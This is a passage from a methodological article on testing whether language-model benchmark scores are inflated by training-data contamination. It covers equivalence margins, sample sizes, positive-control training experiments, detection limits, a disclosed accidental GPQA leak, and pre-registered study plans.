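$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}} = \frac{\sqrt{49.8}}{500} \approx 1.41 \text{ points},$$

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points. The result is compatible with no drop at all, but also with a drop of 4 points.

To support a claim of robustness, researchers need an equivalence margin, the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop as large as the margin and one to rule out a rise that large. If each test uses the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies inside the margin. Here that interval runs from about −0.3 to 4.3 points, so the data support equivalence within 5 points but not within 3.

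Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the interval. Otherwise, they could pick 5 points because it lets them claim success. Lakens recommends basing the margin on the smallest effect that would matter. For example, if one model leads another by 4 points and the question is whether that lead is real, a 5-point margin is too wide.

Few published claims meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that compressing a model had left its performance essentially unchanged. None came with a margin set in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In about 71% of them, the data showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence within 2 points.

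The number of items needed depends on how often results change between the two versions. If the true drop is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about

$$n = \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p_d}{m^2}$$

items, where $p_d$ is the share of items whose result changes and $m$ is the margin. In the example, $p_d$ is 10%, so a 5-point margin needs about 340 items and a 3-point margin about 950. With only 500 items, even a model with no true drop would pass the 3-point test just 37% of the time. If the true drop is 2 points, showing that it is below 3 takes about 6,200 items.

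Singh's tables use 0.84 in place of 1.282. That gives an 80% chance of ruling out a drop, but a 60% chance of ruling out both a drop and a rise. Testing only for a drop is reasonable when the claim is that the model doesn't get worse. A large rise would still deserve attention, because the variant may be easier, which could hide some memorisation.

A drop can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared 12 models on English and Korean versions of a puzzle benchmark. Four models' scores differed significantly in paired tests, but by at most 4.8 points, and all 12 were equivalent within 10 points. A 10-point margin may be fine for checking that two translations are roughly equally difficult, but it would be too wide for a study of overfitting, because the largest drops on GSM1k were about 8 points.

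Scores can be equivalent even when different answers are correct. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of these they got different items right. A claim about individual answers therefore needs its own margin for the loss rate beyond the re-run baseline.

### Whether the variant could have revealed memorisation

More questions won't help if the variant can't detect memorisation, for example because the model recognises memorised questions in any wording. Researchers can check for this with a positive control:

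1. Take a model that hasn't seen the original test, and measure its accuracy on the original and the variant.
2. Train a copy of the model on the original questions and answers.
3. Measure the copy's accuracy on both versions.
4. Compare the gains. If the copy gains 40 points on the original and 10 on the variant, the variant has revealed 30 points of inflation. If it gains 40 on both, the variant can't detect this kind of training.

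In an early experiment, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained models on reworded test items, including the problem about Janet's ducks, and then gave them the original test. The results, reported in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed how well memorised content can carry over between wordings.

| Test | Model | Before training | After training on reworded items |
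|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| MMLU | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| HumanEval | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

Developers often check for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words from the test. In Yang and colleagues' trials, a search for shared ten-word strings missed all the reworded test items. The training in these trials was much more intensive than accidental exposure would be, with 16 passes over the data for MMLU.

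They also found a GSM8K training problem that differs from a test problem only in its names and numbers. A model that has learned the solution to such a problem could also pass a variant with changed numbers. They leave open whether this should count as contamination.

In *ConStat*, Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) deliberately contaminated 61 models as positive controls, training 46 on the original wording of a benchmark and 15 on rephrased questions. A paraphrased test revealed contamination in 41 of the 46. New questions written by GPT-4 Turbo revealed it in 60 of all 61. On GSM8K, the models that the paraphrased test missed were mostly trained on rephrased questions or given a single pass through the data, both of which are closer to what might happen by accident.

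Dekoninck and colleagues trained each model on only half of a benchmark, so they could measure the true inflation in its score by comparing the two halves. Their estimates from new questions correlated strongly with this measure (r² = 0.94). However, Phi-2, one of the two models they started from, may already have been contaminated, given the Phi family's results on GSM1k.

New questions don't always reveal that a model was trained on a test. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) trained Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data, on half of MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about short stories.

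| Training | Half used for training | Other half | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| New stories with the same underlying logic | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |

The model improved by about 20 points on both halves, so a rebuilt test made the same way as MuSR would have shown almost no drop. Its score on TrueDetective, a related test of detective puzzles, didn't improve, but this comparison is weak because the model was near chance on that test (about 24%).

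Whether the MuSR result counts as overfitting depends on what the score is used to show. The model got better at new MuSR questions, so the score is a fair measure of that skill, but it would be misleading as evidence of better reasoning in general. The training examples included worked reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, so the model may have learned a useful method for this kind of story. Training on other examples with similar text barely changed the MuSR score, which suggests that general practice wasn't enough to raise it.

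Results differed on other tests. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, training on exact copies of half the tasks raised the score by 17 points on that half but only 2 on the other, so new questions would have made the training easy to detect. Training on rewritten versions of the MBPP tasks also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the target, one on which the model scores well above chance.

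They also tried a smaller dose, mixing four rewritten versions of each MuSR question into 10,000 ordinary examples. Three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than copies trained without the rewrites. For Olmo 3, part of this gap arose because the score of the copy trained without rewrites fell during training. They based the dose on how often rewritten MBPP tasks occur in Olmo 3's data. But simple programming tasks are probably much more common online than MuSR's stories, and the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

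*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used positive controls to compare 20 ways of updating a test, with 10 models and five benchmarks. None of the updates resisted contamination significantly better than the unchanged test on all five benchmarks. This standard is demanding, because a method that worked well on four of the five would still fail it.

A positive control should also resemble the training researchers worry about. For example, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that further reinforcement learning can hide some of the evidence that contamination detectors use.

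### How much contamination a test can miss

Even a variant that works in a positive control can fail to reveal a small leak. If 10% of the questions leaked and memorisation raises accuracy on those by 30 points, the total score rises by only 3 points. With an equivalence margin of 5 points, the two tests could still be judged equivalent.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, make a similar argument about audits that look for differences in how a model responds to questions it has and hasn't seen. An audit can find no evidence either because the test is clean or because the audit is too weak. Their approximate formula for the smallest share of leaked questions that an audit has an 80% chance of detecting is

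$$\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of questions and $e$ is how far exposure shifts the audit's measurement, in standard deviations. With 400 questions and a shift of half a standard deviation, at least a quarter of the questions would have to be leaked.

Researchers can estimate $e$ from questions they know to be clean or leaked. But when Shihab and colleagues used the formula to choose the size of their own audits, it failed in all nine cases that had passed their checks on the control questions. Simulating the exact test they planned to run was more reliable.

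They also trained a very small model on 200 reading-comprehension questions. Exact copies left the strongest traces, followed by paraphrases, then copies with shuffled words. Calibrating an audit on exact copies could therefore greatly overstate its chance of detecting paraphrases.

### The reworded GPQA questions

In July 2026, a German research consortium disclosed that it had accidentally trained a model, Soofi S, on reworded test questions (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*). One of the training datasets was meant to contain paraphrases of the training questions from 25 benchmarks, but it also contained English and German paraphrases of GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

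Benchmarks usually have separate training and test questions, but GPQA has only test questions, and the website that hosts them labels them "train" by default. The consortium's program selected training data by label, so it included the GPQA questions. The same error affected three other benchmarks, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

The developers had tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing unusual. The score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no jump when the contaminated data was added. Over the same period, the HumanEval score rose by 18.3 points and the score on MMLU's science and mathematics questions rose by 9.0 points. People outside the project found the problem by reading the published training data.

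Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated every model's average without them. They don't know how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions, and they can't work it out from the size of the other gains. A paraphrased GPQA might not help much either, because the model had learned the questions from paraphrases. New questions of the same kind would be a better test.

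Repeating the later stage of training without the GPQA items would give the most direct answer, but that stage used about a quarter of the training tokens, so a full repeat would take a lot of compute. A smaller experiment could continue training two copies of an earlier checkpoint on a small sample of the data, one with the GPQA items and one without. The result would be less exact, because the effect of the leaked items may depend on what else the model trains on and for how long.

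The consortium now checks each dataset against a list of approved training questions, which addresses the cause. It also searches the final data for strings of words shared with its tests, but this search is unlikely to catch paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several developers' filters and other standard methods to rewritten test questions in Olmo 3's data. Together, these methods removed 11% of the rewritten competitive-programming problems and under 1% of the rewritten MBPP problems.

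### Comparing one model with the others

When researchers have many models' scores on both tests, they can plot each model's variant score against its original score and fit a line. The line shows the typical variant score for a given original score. A model well below the line has dropped more than models with similar original scores typically do.

As the Rasch example showed, it helps to compare drops in log-odds. Suppose four reference models have these scores:

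| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60% | 50% |
| Model 2 | 70% | 61% |
| Model 3 | 80% | 73% |
| Model 4 | 90% | 86% |

The scores of all four peer models fall by about 0.4 in log-odds. A fifth model that scores 85% on the original should therefore score about 79% on the variant. If it scores 70%, it has dropped 15 points. The peers' results suggest that 6 of those points come from added difficulty, which leaves the model 9 points below its expected score.

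A real study needs many more than four models. The model under examination should be left out of the fit, because including it would shift the line towards its own scores. Dekoninck and colleagues used 20 reference models and a random guesser, and fitted a smooth curve in the opposite direction, predicting the original score from the variant score. They resampled both the models and the questions to estimate the uncertainty. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B scored 39.0%, about 8 points more than predicted, with a lower confidence limit of 4.5 points. This agrees with the Mistral family's results on GSM1k.

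A large distance from the line can have other causes. Phi-2 scored 39 points more on GSM8K than its result on MathQA predicted. But models could write out their reasoning on GSM8K, while in Dekoninck and colleagues' version of MathQA they had to choose an option immediately. The researchers suspect that this difference explains much of the gap, since Phi-2's developers had trained it to reason in writing. Models chosen for their high original scores should also fall somewhat below the line because of the winner's curse.

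The method fails when all the reference models share the same contamination, because the effect looks like added difficulty. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others to find suspicious ones, and removed Mistral-7B. This check can find a few contaminated models among clean ones, but it can't detect contamination that all the models share.

A clean model can reveal contamination that other models share. If the variant in the example is no harder than the original, a clean model might score 80% on both, which would put it 7 points above the line. Researchers should therefore look at models both above and below the line, and include some trained before the original test existed. Those older models are often much weaker, so their scores may provide little evidence about how difficult the hardest questions are.

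### What to write down before testing

The table gives an example of a plan for a study of GSM8K.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model solves GSM8K problems regardless of their wording and numbers |
| Variants | A paraphrase and a changed-numbers version of 1,000 questions, with new numbers of the same length as the old |
| Measurement | The prompt, temperature, number of runs, length limit and grading program |
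| Margin | A drop of 3 points, after subtracting the measured difficulty shift |
| Exclusions | Any question where two solvers who haven't seen the key disagree with it, removed from all versions before the model's answers are opened |
| Result against robustness | On either variant, the whole 90% interval for the drop is above 3 points |

If the interval is entirely within 3 points of zero on both variants, the results support the claim. If it includes 3 points on either variant and neither variant's result counts against the claim, the study is inconclusive and needs more questions. The interval must allow for uncertainty in the difficulty shift, which may require more than 1,000 questions. The plan should also include a positive control and specify how much inflation the variants must reveal before a small drop can count as evidence of robustness.

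Fixing the grading program in advance matters because a researcher who tried several answer-extraction rules after seeing the results could make a drop in scores appear or disappear. Singh changed only the rule for extracting answers from one model's saved GSM8K responses, and the model's score rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

The plan also has to be precise enough to follow. Singh's plan called for a 2-point margin, and also for each claim's own margin "when it states one". None of the claims stated one, but Singh at first used the largest difference that each source had reported, which raised the number of claims below the required sample size from one to five. Singh later returned to the 2-point margin, which brought the number back to one. Shihab and colleagues couldn't apply one of their two criteria for success because it required a kind of prediction interval that their study didn't produce.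 A trial run on invented data would probably have revealed both problems.

Researchers sometimes have good reasons to change a plan, such as discovering a faulty answer key halfway through. Singh recorded the date of each change and whether anyone had seen the results by then. Readers can then judge a correction made before anyone saw the results differently from one that turned a failure into a success.
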